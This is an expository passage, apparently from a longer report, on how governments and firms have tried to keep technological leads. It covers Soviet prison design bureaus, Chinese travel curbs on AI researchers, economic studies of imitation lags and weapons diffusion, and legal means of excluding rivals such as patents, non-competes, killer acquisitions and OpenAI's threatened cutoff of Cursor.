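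Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that June but kept controls on machinery until 1843. The witnesses it had heard disagreed about how much foreigners could learn without British workers. London engineers thought the French could copy the new textile machines from drawings, while manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought they would need a full-size machine. One Manchester millwright said the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Thousands of British workers, perhaps tens of thousands, took jobs on the Continent between 1815 and 1870. Yet British industry was still far ahead of Germany's in 1860, so its lead can't have depended much on keeping artisans at home.

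### Soviet prison laboratories

The Soviet secret police ran laboratories and design offices staffed by prisoners, which Russians called *sharashki*. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, led the design of a bomber in one of them before the government freed him in 1941. The police arrested the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in 1938 and sent him to a gold mine in the far east, where he nearly died. He reached Tupolev's prison office in 1940, later worked on rocket engines at a prison office in Kazan, and regained his freedom in 1944. In 1957 his team launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

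Most of the engineers in these offices were there because Stalin's police had arrested them on false charges, not to keep them away from foreigners, though the offices did that too. The offices got some work out of people who might otherwise have died in the camps. The system shows that prisoners can do excellent engineering, especially with some hope of release, but not that they work better than free people. The purges also killed Ivan Kleymyonov and Georgy Langemak, who had run Korolev's institute, and we can't know what they would have built.

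### Closed cities and exit visas

From 1946 the Soviet government built ten closed cities for its nuclear weapons programme. They eventually housed about 700,000 people. Soviet maps omitted the cities, and guards checked passes at the fences. At first most residents couldn't leave even for a holiday. Later they could travel within the country, but hardly any could go abroad. In return they had better food, housing and pay than most Soviet citizens, and many of them valued living in a closed city for that reason.

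No senior Soviet bomb designer is known to have defected in more than forty years. That record is impressive, although the designers' secrets were less useful to the United States, which had similar weapons, than to a country without any. But secrecy also made it hard for scientists to discuss in public what had gone wrong when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in 1957 near the closed city now called Ozersk. The explosion contaminated a large area, and the government did not admit it until 1989.

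Even outside the closed cities, Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to leave the country. Officials often refused scientists on the grounds that they knew secrets, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his security clearance in 1968. In 1975 the government cited his knowledge of secrets when it refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize. Many scientists who applied to emigrate lost their jobs and then waited for years, so neither the Soviet Union nor the country they hoped to move to benefited much from their training.

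In August 1972 the Soviet government also began charging emigrants a tax for their higher education. The tax could come to several years' pay, which few people could afford. The government stopped collecting it the following year, after protests abroad and pressure from the US Congress.

In 1950 the United States accused Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist in California, of being a communist and took away his clearance. When he tried to go home to China, officials stopped him from leaving for five years, hoping his secret knowledge would go out of date. They then let him go, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. The delay did not remove his general skill as an engineer and organizer, which was probably what China needed most.

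### After the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, pay in the closed cities collapsed and foreign governments feared that weapons scientists would sell their skills. In 1992 Russian police stopped a group of missile engineers bound for North Korea at a Moscow airport. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by founding the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

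A survey of about 600 Russian scientists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005, found that roughly a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less willing, though the grants may have gone to people who already preferred to work with the West. Congress's auditors checked projects under a separate American programme meant for weapons scientists, and reported in 2007 that more than half of the scientists in them had not claimed any weapons experience.

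The feared exodus of Soviet weapons scientists never came, though some knowledge got out. In 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert with a long career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had helped Iran to develop explosives. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where the newer nuclear states found their workforce, if not among unemployed Soviet scientists. Many had probably trained their own people, which an exit ban in another country can't prevent.

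Mathematicians left in larger numbers. More than 1,000 emigrated, a few hundred of them to the United States, and the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied the effects. American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers published less and often moved to weaker universities. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, so total output grew little. Because jobs were limited, the results reflect competition for them as well as the spread of ideas.

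Ina Ganguli (2015) traced the spread of ideas more directly by counting how often Americans cited Soviet-era research. After scientists moved to the United States, citations to their Soviet-era papers rose relative to similar papers by others. The effect was strongest for influential papers and for papers that Americans could already read. Publication alone had therefore not been enough to get Americans to use the work, and meeting the scientists seems to have helped.

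### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, leading academics and heads of state firms. In 2025 officials told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not forbid it. By May 2026 some of the most important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not necessarily by rank. The details come from unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the rule covers.

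China has since extended its travel curbs to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). People can still ask for permission to travel, but officials can keep a researcher's family at home while the researcher is abroad, which makes defection much harder.

A public set of Chinese rules on leaving the country took effect on 15 September 2026. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026). Officials can also stop people from leaving if they endanger industrial or technological security by breaking the rules on importing or exporting technology. In AFP's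 *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that such offences are vague and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from actual cases.

These offences may soon cover much more AI work. In October China proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some large models, to its export-control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The list was still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies already had to register such exports. An engineer who helps move a model abroad without registering the export might therefore risk an exit ban.

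The Chinese government can use travel limits as leverage, and a ban that lasted only months helped it keep the AI company Manus out of American ownership. Manus was founded in China and had moved to Singapore before the American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. Chinese authorities barred Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China, and in April 2026 they ordered the companies to undo the sale. Investors bought the shares back from Meta. By 8 October both men could travel again, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*.

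Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so the travel limits mainly protect unpublished skill and the researchers' future work. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li says of the wider barriers to movement between the two countries, "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Li expects that elite researchers will keep some ability to cross borders, but that students and mid-career engineers will find it harder.

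China can enforce its rules far better than Britain could, because border officers can check passports against a list. But it may face the same problem with people who have already left. The Straits Times suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. Those engineers would take less knowledge with them, but China would lose whatever they learned later.

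## How long technological leads have lasted in industry and weapons

Most of the cases so far are famous ones in which a government tried hard to keep a technology to itself. Economists have measured how long innovators stayed ahead in more ordinary cases, such as new drugs, chemicals and machines.

How long a technological lead lasts depends on what counts as catching up. The lead could be said to end when a rival builds a first working copy, when a rival matches the leader's quality, or when most companies or countries use the technology. These events can be decades apart. The first copy matters most to a monopolist when even a crude version would let a rival resist, as it did with the atomic bomb.

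### The first competitor in a market

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long 46 major new products were on sale in the United States before later competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They think the main reason was that knowledge and skills came to move more easily between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage, and that the growth of markets also contributed.

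The 46 products are spread over a century, so each decade has only a few, and one or two very slow cases could change an average a lot. Recent products also had less time to show a long gap, since a paper published in 2001 could not record a gap of more than 21 years for a product launched in 1980. This limit probably explains only a small part of such a large fall. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a survey of research on early entrants, also finds that competitors seem to respond faster than they used to. But it notes that studies differ on who counts as a first mover and on whether to start counting from the technology, the product or the market.

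Larger markets may shorten leads by attracting more rivals. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of catching up in any year, independently of the others. A leader with one rival then stays ahead for ten years on average. With five rivals, the chance that at least one catches up in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the average lead falls to about 2.4 years. (These numbers are invented, and real rivals learn from each other.) A monopolist could therefore gain a lot of time by removing most of its rivals, but much less by removing only the weakest.

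### How soon rivals find out

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, by the economist Edwin Mansfield (1985), found from data on 100 American firms that rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the firms knew when their rivals had learned something. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021) asked Belgian firms similar questions in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*. In trial interviews, managers found it easy to say whether information had leaked but hard to say, even roughly, how long it had taken. The researchers therefore based most of their analysis on whether leaks happened, not on how long they took.

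Citations give a less subjective measure. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag before one firm cites another's work is 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, as expected, because a firm has to do some work of its own before it cites another's.

Many leaks are deliberate. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American companies that ran minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten traded know-how with engineers elsewhere, sometimes at direct competitors, and some trained a competitor's workers for free. They expected useful information in return. The eleventh, Quanex, let no visitors into its plant and believed this protected its methods.

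One of the more open companies kept a small improvement in rolling steel to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape nobody else could make. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Leads in industry are short partly because companies gain from sharing. A government could forbid such exchanges if it valued its lead more than the information its own engineers would lose.

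### How long copying takes

Mansfield also worked with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner on a 1981 study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that legal imitation by a rival cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took about 70% as long.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator. In many of these cases, the innovator had gained know-how from making similar products, and no patent disclosed it. Patents stopped few imitators, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

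The study's main weakness is that 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet. For those, the researchers relied on estimates from the innovating firm, which may have overrated how hard its product was to copy. The sample also came only from major firms in the northeastern United States.

We can combine the two kinds of result to estimate a lead. Suppose an invention takes five years to develop, a rival learns how it works one year after launch, and copying it takes 70% as long as developing it. The rival's product then appears 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5 years after launch. Other assumptions give very different answers.

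| When the rival starts | Time it needs | Innovator's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year after launch | 2 years (40%) | 3 years |
| One year after launch | 3.5 years (70%) | 4.5 years |
| One year after launch | 5 years (100%) | 6 years |
| 18 months after the innovator starts | 3.5 years (70%) | None |
| 18 months after the innovator starts | 5 years (100%) | 1.5 years |

The last two rows matter because Mansfield found that news of development decisions leaks too. As Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen point out, a rival that hears of a project early can start its own long before the innovator's product reaches the market. The rival can't take apart a product that doesn't exist yet, so it will probably need longer than 70% of the original time, but it may still save years.

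In this calculation, secrecy and denial only delay the copy. Each extra year before rivals find out adds a year to the lead, and forcing them to repeat all five years of work adds a year and a half. The leader can stay ahead longer if it keeps improving its product. A rival that takes 4.5 years to copy each new version will stay 4.5 years behind unless it starts inventing on its own.

### Spread between countries

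Technologies take much longer to reach the whole world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, so the two economists inferred the date from how its use grew. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains that these growth curves have much the same shape everywhere, but are shifted to the right in countries where the technology arrived later. The size of the shift gives the lag. The estimated lag therefore depends on the model, though not very much. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gave 47 years, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, which applied the method to 31 technologies, gave 41.

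A technology can arrive in a country without people using it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them. For example, Uruguay had electricity long before 1990, but its electricity production that year had only reached the US level of 1949.

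The 45-year average is a poor estimate of how long a monopoly could last. It includes many countries that were too poor to compete, and a country can adopt cars or computers by importing them without being able to make them. Strong rivals adopt new technology much faster. Mansfield notes that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products early, even when someone else invented them.

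These lags are useful as a baseline because in most cases nobody was trying to cause them. Even inside the United States, it generally took more than ten years for all the major coal, steel, railway and brewing companies to start using an important new technique. If a rival adopts a banned technology ten years late, the ban may have caused only part of the delay.

Innovators also spread technology abroad themselves. About 75% of the technologies that American companies passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, compared with about 27% in the 1960s. But Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that companies were warier of sending production processes abroad than products. They thought it was much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process, because the copying would happen inside that firm's factory.

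### Leads in weapons

Major military powers have often copied each other's new weapons within five years.

| Weapon | First country | First rival | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Nearly 3 years |
| Tank, in combat | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 | 1½ years |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
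| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Nuclear submarine, first voyage under nuclear power | United States, January 1955 | Soviet Union, July 1958 | 3½ years |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1¼ years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, first flight test | United States, 1968 | Soviet Union, 1973 | 5 years |
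| Stealth combat aircraft, first flight | United States, June 1981 | Russia, January 2010 | 28½ years |

These are well-known weapons with strong rivals, not a random sample, so an average would mean little. The short intervals also don't show how long copying took, because these rivals, like one in the worked example, started before the innovator had finished. The United States was already building its own intercontinental missile when the Soviet Union flew one, and Soviet physicists had worked on hydrogen bombs since the 1940s.

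The intervals also depend on what counts as the same weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a simpler bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. If that counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American lead lasted nine months. But the American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from a plane.

A rival that has built its first copy of a technology is often still far behind. Germany built only about 20 of its own tanks during the First World War, while Britain and France built thousands. The Soviet Union did not have as many nuclear weapons as the United States until the late 1970s, so the American lead lasted four years if measured to the first Soviet bomb and more than thirty if measured to equal numbers of weapons.

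Stealth aircraft are the exception in the table, even though the basic science wasn't secret. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published equations in 1962 for how radar waves scatter off edges, and American engineers used them to design their first stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union had the theory first, but Russia didn't fly a stealth fighter until 2010. The Soviet collapse in 1991 explains some of the delay, because Russia had little money for new aircraft for years afterwards.

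### Cost, organization and complexity

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that a country can adopt a new way of fighting only if it can pay for the equipment and its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate. The book's cases include aircraft carriers, battle fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers are expensive and hard to organize, since a navy must train thousands of people to launch and land aircraft on a moving ship. Anyone can see how a carrier is used, yet since 1945 only the United States has run a large fleet of big ones. If Horowitz is right, a leader may keep such an advantage for decades without denying anyone the technology.

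An organization's ability to change is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups, on the theory that older groups change less easily. In an exchange published by the scholarly network H-Diplo, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected that a group's size would be a better measure.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that long leads persist because weapons have become far more complex. They say this complexity has greatly reduced the advantage that many scholars think latecomers get from copying the leader's research for free. Imperial Germany could match the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, but China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite spying and globalization. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they say that China also lagged in jet engines and aerospace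 software. Small flaws matter in such complex systems. For example, a fighter with one engine can't safely use an engine with even a 0.1% chance of failing.

The Gillis also stress tacit knowledge. In a War on the Rocks article, they quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Mansfield's study gives this some support from industry, since the products that cost the most to imitate were often those whose makers had special know-how.

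But the comparison between Germany and China doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China began its stealth programme with much weaker industry than the United States. Robert Farley writes in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and intellectual property law also hold China back. He points out that some weapons need treaties to limit their spread because the technical barriers are too low. If he is right, some of the lag that the Gillis attribute to complexity is due to the denial of technology.

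Farley also says that the Gillis pay too little attention to the arms trade. About twenty countries have bought or ordered the American F-35 stealth fighter, although hardly any of them could build one. Stealth has therefore spread even though it is very hard to copy. The buyers depend on the United States for parts and software, so these sales threaten its lead much less than a foreign copy would.

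Since the Gillis wrote, China has built hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters and replaced the Russian engines used in the early aircraft with its own. Outsiders can't easily tell how close the J-20 is to American quality, but China's lag looks long rather than permanent.

Leads in industry shrank over the twentieth century, but complexity could still have been making leads in weapons longer. Agarwal and Gort timed the arrival of any competitor, even one with an inferior product, whereas the Gillis ask when a rival matches the best. Modern communications may help a rival to produce something similar sooner, while complexity makes it harder to produce something as good. A monopolist would then face challengers earlier, but they would stay weak for longer.

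### Leads defended by force

These studies provide little evidence about how long a lead could last if its holder used force to protect it. Mansfield and his colleagues counted only legal imitation, and companies can't lawfully destroy a competitor's laboratory or imprison its engineers. Most of the innovators in these samples wanted profits, and they could often make more by selling or licensing a technology than by keeping it to themselves.

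The leading countries in the weapons table also held back from attacking their rivals, except in the case of the tank, when Britain and Germany were already at war. Admiral John Fisher, who had the *Dreadnought* built, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, but the king thought he was mad. The United States also decided not to attack the Soviet Union to preserve the American atomic monopoly.

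A table like this also leaves out the most successful uses of force. Syria, for example, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed, so it has no catch-up date to include. If we average only the leads that have ended, we underestimate how long leads can last.

A leader could also extend its lead by force. A rival that needs 3.5 years to copy a technology will never finish if the leader finds and destroys its project every three years. The length of the lead would then depend on whether the leader could keep finding these projects and was willing to keep attacking them, which studies of how quickly companies copy each other's products don't measure.

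## Patents, trade secrets and standards as means of excluding rivals

A company can't lawfully destroy a competitor's laboratory, but it has several legal ways to keep competitors out of a market.

| Instrument | How it excludes a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking patent | A court can forbid others to use the invention, even in a product that improves on it | It expires, and it has no force in countries that didn't grant it |
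| Patent thicket | So many patents cover one product that a newcomer must bargain with dozens of owners | The owners often block each other too, so they agree to share |
| Trade-secret suit | A court can stop a rival from using stolen information | Anyone may discover the secret independently or take apart a product they have bought |
| Non-compete agreement | Employees promise not to join a rival for some time after they leave | Some places, including California, don't enforce it |
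| Control of a standard or interface | Customers won't buy products that can't connect to the dominant system | Rivals can build a converter or a system of their own |
| Purchase of the rival | The buyer closes the competing project | Authorities may forbid the purchase, and new rivals may appear |
| Refusal to supply | The rival loses a part or service it needs | Other suppliers may step in |

Patents are an odd tool for keeping technology from rivals, because an inventor has to publish the invention to get one. A foreign government that is willing to ignore the patent can read it to learn how the invention works.

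### The Wright brothers' patent

Wilbur and Orville Wright received an American patent in 1906 for their method of controlling an aircraft. The pilot twisted the wings so that one side got more lift, and turned the rudder to keep the aircraft straight. Other builders used ailerons, hinged flaps on the wings, but the Wrights claimed their patent covered those too. They filed a series of lawsuits between 1909 and 1917, according to Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*, and their main opponent was the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss. The ABA Journal reports that a judge called them "pioneer inventors in the aeroplane art" and that an appeals court upheld his ruling in their favor in January 1914. Curtiss then changed his controls so that only one aileron moved at a time, and the Wright company had to sue again.

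The Wrights' patent did little to hold back European aircraft builders. A German court rejected its central claim in 1912 because the Wrights' method was already public, and French builders kept working while the French case dragged on. The Wrights could therefore exclude Americans much more easily than foreigners, and by 1914 the main European powers had far larger air forces than the United States.

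In 1917, the United States was preparing to enter the First World War and needed thousands of aircraft. Wright-Martin, which now owned the patent, wanted a 5% royalty. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a government aviation committee proposed a patent pool in March with a 1.25% royalty. The committee promised manufacturers large orders and threatened to take the patents if they refused. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately won contracts worth millions of dollars.

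The pool, known as the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, opened on 24 July 1917 and soon held nearly 200 patents, as *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* describes. Members could use all of them for a fixed fee per aircraft, and most of the fee went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. Critics attacked the pool as an illegal trust, but it lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department negotiated its end.

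It is less clear how much harm the patent did. The United States had no acceptable combat aircraft of its own design when it entered the war, and many writers blame the lawsuits. Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) points out that the army had also neglected aviation, and that American factories struggled even to build European models under licence. Those production problems continued after the pool had settled the patent dispute, so the patent can't have been the only cause. The economists Ron Katznelson and John Howells go further, arguing that the patent never stopped anyone from making aircraft, and that the government, almost the only buyer, used the supposed deadlock to get the patents cheaply. Even if they are right, the government was willing to override the patent owners once their terms became expensive.

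Germany later did the same thing more brutally. Hugo Junkers had enforced his aircraft patents against rivals such as Claude Dornier and Willy Messerschmitt, according to WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation*. In 1933 the Nazi government, which wanted his factories for rearmament, forced him to hand over the patents and then control of his companies.

### The Bell decree

In the 1950s the Bell System provided most American telephone service. Its local companies bought equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to break up this arrangement. It settled in January 1956 for a decree that left Bell intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and barred it from any business except telecommunications.

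Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used this decree to measure how much the patents had held others back. It freed 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all American patents in force. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications, because Bell's research laboratory also worked on basic science and had invented the transistor.

In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954, when Bell offered to settle by licensing all its patents for reasonable royalties. With the decree, a Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more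 than the estimated 0.115 or so it would have received without it. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from everyone else by 6%.

Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, since patent examiners add some of them. But four large companies that already shared patents with Bell, and so gained nothing from the decree, did not start citing Bell more, which makes it unlikely that Bell's fields had simply become more popular. The difference between the two groups also disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired, as expected if the patents had been the obstacle.

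The economists found no increase in follow-on innovation in telecommunications, the industry the government was trying to open up. Anyone could now use Bell's technology to make a telephone, but Bell's operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. Bell's control of the interface and the customers was enough to keep competitors out. Such control would matter less to a government that wanted a technology for its own use, because it would not need Bell's customers.

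Bell also appears to have weakened the decree by delaying its own patent applications. Patents issued after the cut-off date did not have to be licensed for free, and Bell's pending applications began to take unusually long in 1955. Its exclusion of other manufacturers lasted much longer. Regulators let customers connect equipment from other makers in 1968, and a later antitrust case broke up the company in 1984.

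### Buying a rival to close its project

Companies can also remove a competitor before it has a product to sell. Suppose an established company earns $100 million from a drug, and a start-up could finish a competing drug for $20 million. Each company would then earn $35 million, so the start-up would gain $15 million by finishing. If the established company owned both drugs, it would earn $110 million. Finishing the new one would bring it only $10 million more, at a cost of $20 million, so it would stop the project. But it would lose $65 million if the start-up succeeded, so both sides are better off with a sale at any price between $15 million and $65 million. (These numbers are invented and leave out the risk that the drug fails.)

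*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for such deals among more than 16,000 drug projects. Projects bought by a company that already had a drug for the same kind of illness that worked in the same way were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects bought by companies without a competing drug. The drop was concentrated among buyers with the most to lose, those with few competitors and a patent far from expiring. Purchases of competing projects also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the government.

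The economists estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to shut down a project. They infer this motive from what happened afterwards, but they tested several other explanations. For instance, buyers did not seem to be closing projects to reuse the technology or the staff, since only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer. The overall effect on society is unclear, because the hope of selling a company also encourages people to start one.

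Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, where outsiders can't follow individual projects through official trials. AI companies also make deals other than ordinary acquisitions. In December 2025, Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, which designed competing chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder. Nvidia planned to use the technology, so this was not a killer acquisition, but Groq lost much of its leadership.

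Competition authorities often act too late to undo a purchase. Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the US government sued over both deals in 2020. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly, largely because YouTube and TikTok, which was developed in China, had become strong competitors despite the purchases.

### Suing over secrets and tying down staff

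Michigan began allowing the enforcement of non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an old statute during a reform of competition law. The state had refused to enforce them for decades. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors between employers, and found that Michigan's inventors became less likely to change jobs, compared with inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest for inventors with narrow specialities, who had few places to go except a competitor. Because it relies on patent records, the study leaves out moves by people who never patented again.

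Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that Michigan lost inventors to states that did not enforce non-compete agreements, and that the most productive were especially likely to leave. A state that enforces these agreements may therefore help its companies keep secrets but drive away some of its best engineers, as Venice did with its glassmakers.

Most leading American AI laboratories are in California, which has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century. Britain enforces reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff there to non-competes of up to a year. AI changes so quickly that an engineer kept idle for a year may find much of their knowledge out of date.

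California companies can still sue over trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its engineers to get its source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI, only that eight employees had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She rejected a revised complaint in June, ruling that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

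Under that reasoning, a laboratory can sue over copied files but can't easily stop a rival from hiring the people who know how its models work, so tacit knowledge can still move between American laboratories.

Apple has had more success against OpenAI, which wants to sell its own devices. Apple sued in July 2026, claiming among other things that OpenAI staff had used a stolen laptop to access Apple's files. In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information, after the judge indicated he would probably act. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* describes OpenAI's countersuit, which accuses Apple of pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI. OpenAI says one supplier moved its OpenAI work to the night shift to keep it away from Apple's. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, a large customer can make it harder for a newcomer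 to get parts even if that customer neither owns the suppliers nor has an exclusive contract with them.

Patents have played a much smaller part in AI. Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, since 2019, but it is not known to have sued any competitor over it. Infringement would be hard to prove because it would happen inside a rival's own data centre, and other large companies could countersue over patents of their own.

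### Interfaces and refusal to supply

Nvidia released its CUDA software in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. Researchers have since written a great deal of code for it, and a company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest its programs. Nvidia's licence also restricts translating compiled CUDA programs to run on competing chips.

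This has not kept out the richest rivals. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Popular programming tools such as PyTorch also run on several makers' chips. Smaller customers are probably more tied to CUDA, because they can't spare engineers to switch. Courts sometimes help rivals too. In 2021 the US Supreme Court allowed Google to copy parts of the interface of Java, a programming language owned by Oracle, so that programmers could write for Android in a familiar way.

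Authorities have intervened faster when a company cut off access outright. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses, although its own assistant would stay. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy. American courts are more reluctant to intervene. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with.

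OpenAI tried to use that freedom against SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and it was already training a model with Cursor. Cursor's customers used OpenAI's models through the tool, so OpenAI was now supplying a competitor.

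On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and withhold its future models. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI gave distrust as the reason, saying that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Those terms restrict the use of its outputs to train competing models. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to act, and outsiders can't tell from its statement how much that mattered.

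OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement giving the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family. The deal adds stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

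The threat was also weaker than it looked. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, notes that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying OpenAI directly. They could also have switched to other companies' models. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. The threat may have won OpenAI better contract terms, but it did not remove a competitor.

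### When the firm and the state act together

Companies usually exclude rivals to make money, so they will often sell access for a high enough price. Governments can overrule them, but a government that shared a company's interest in exclusion might protect it, as the US Defense Department did for Bell. The department relied on Bell's laboratories for weapons research, so it lobbied against a break-up. The defence secretary wrote that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Bell had already used the Korean War to get the break-up lawsuit frozen.

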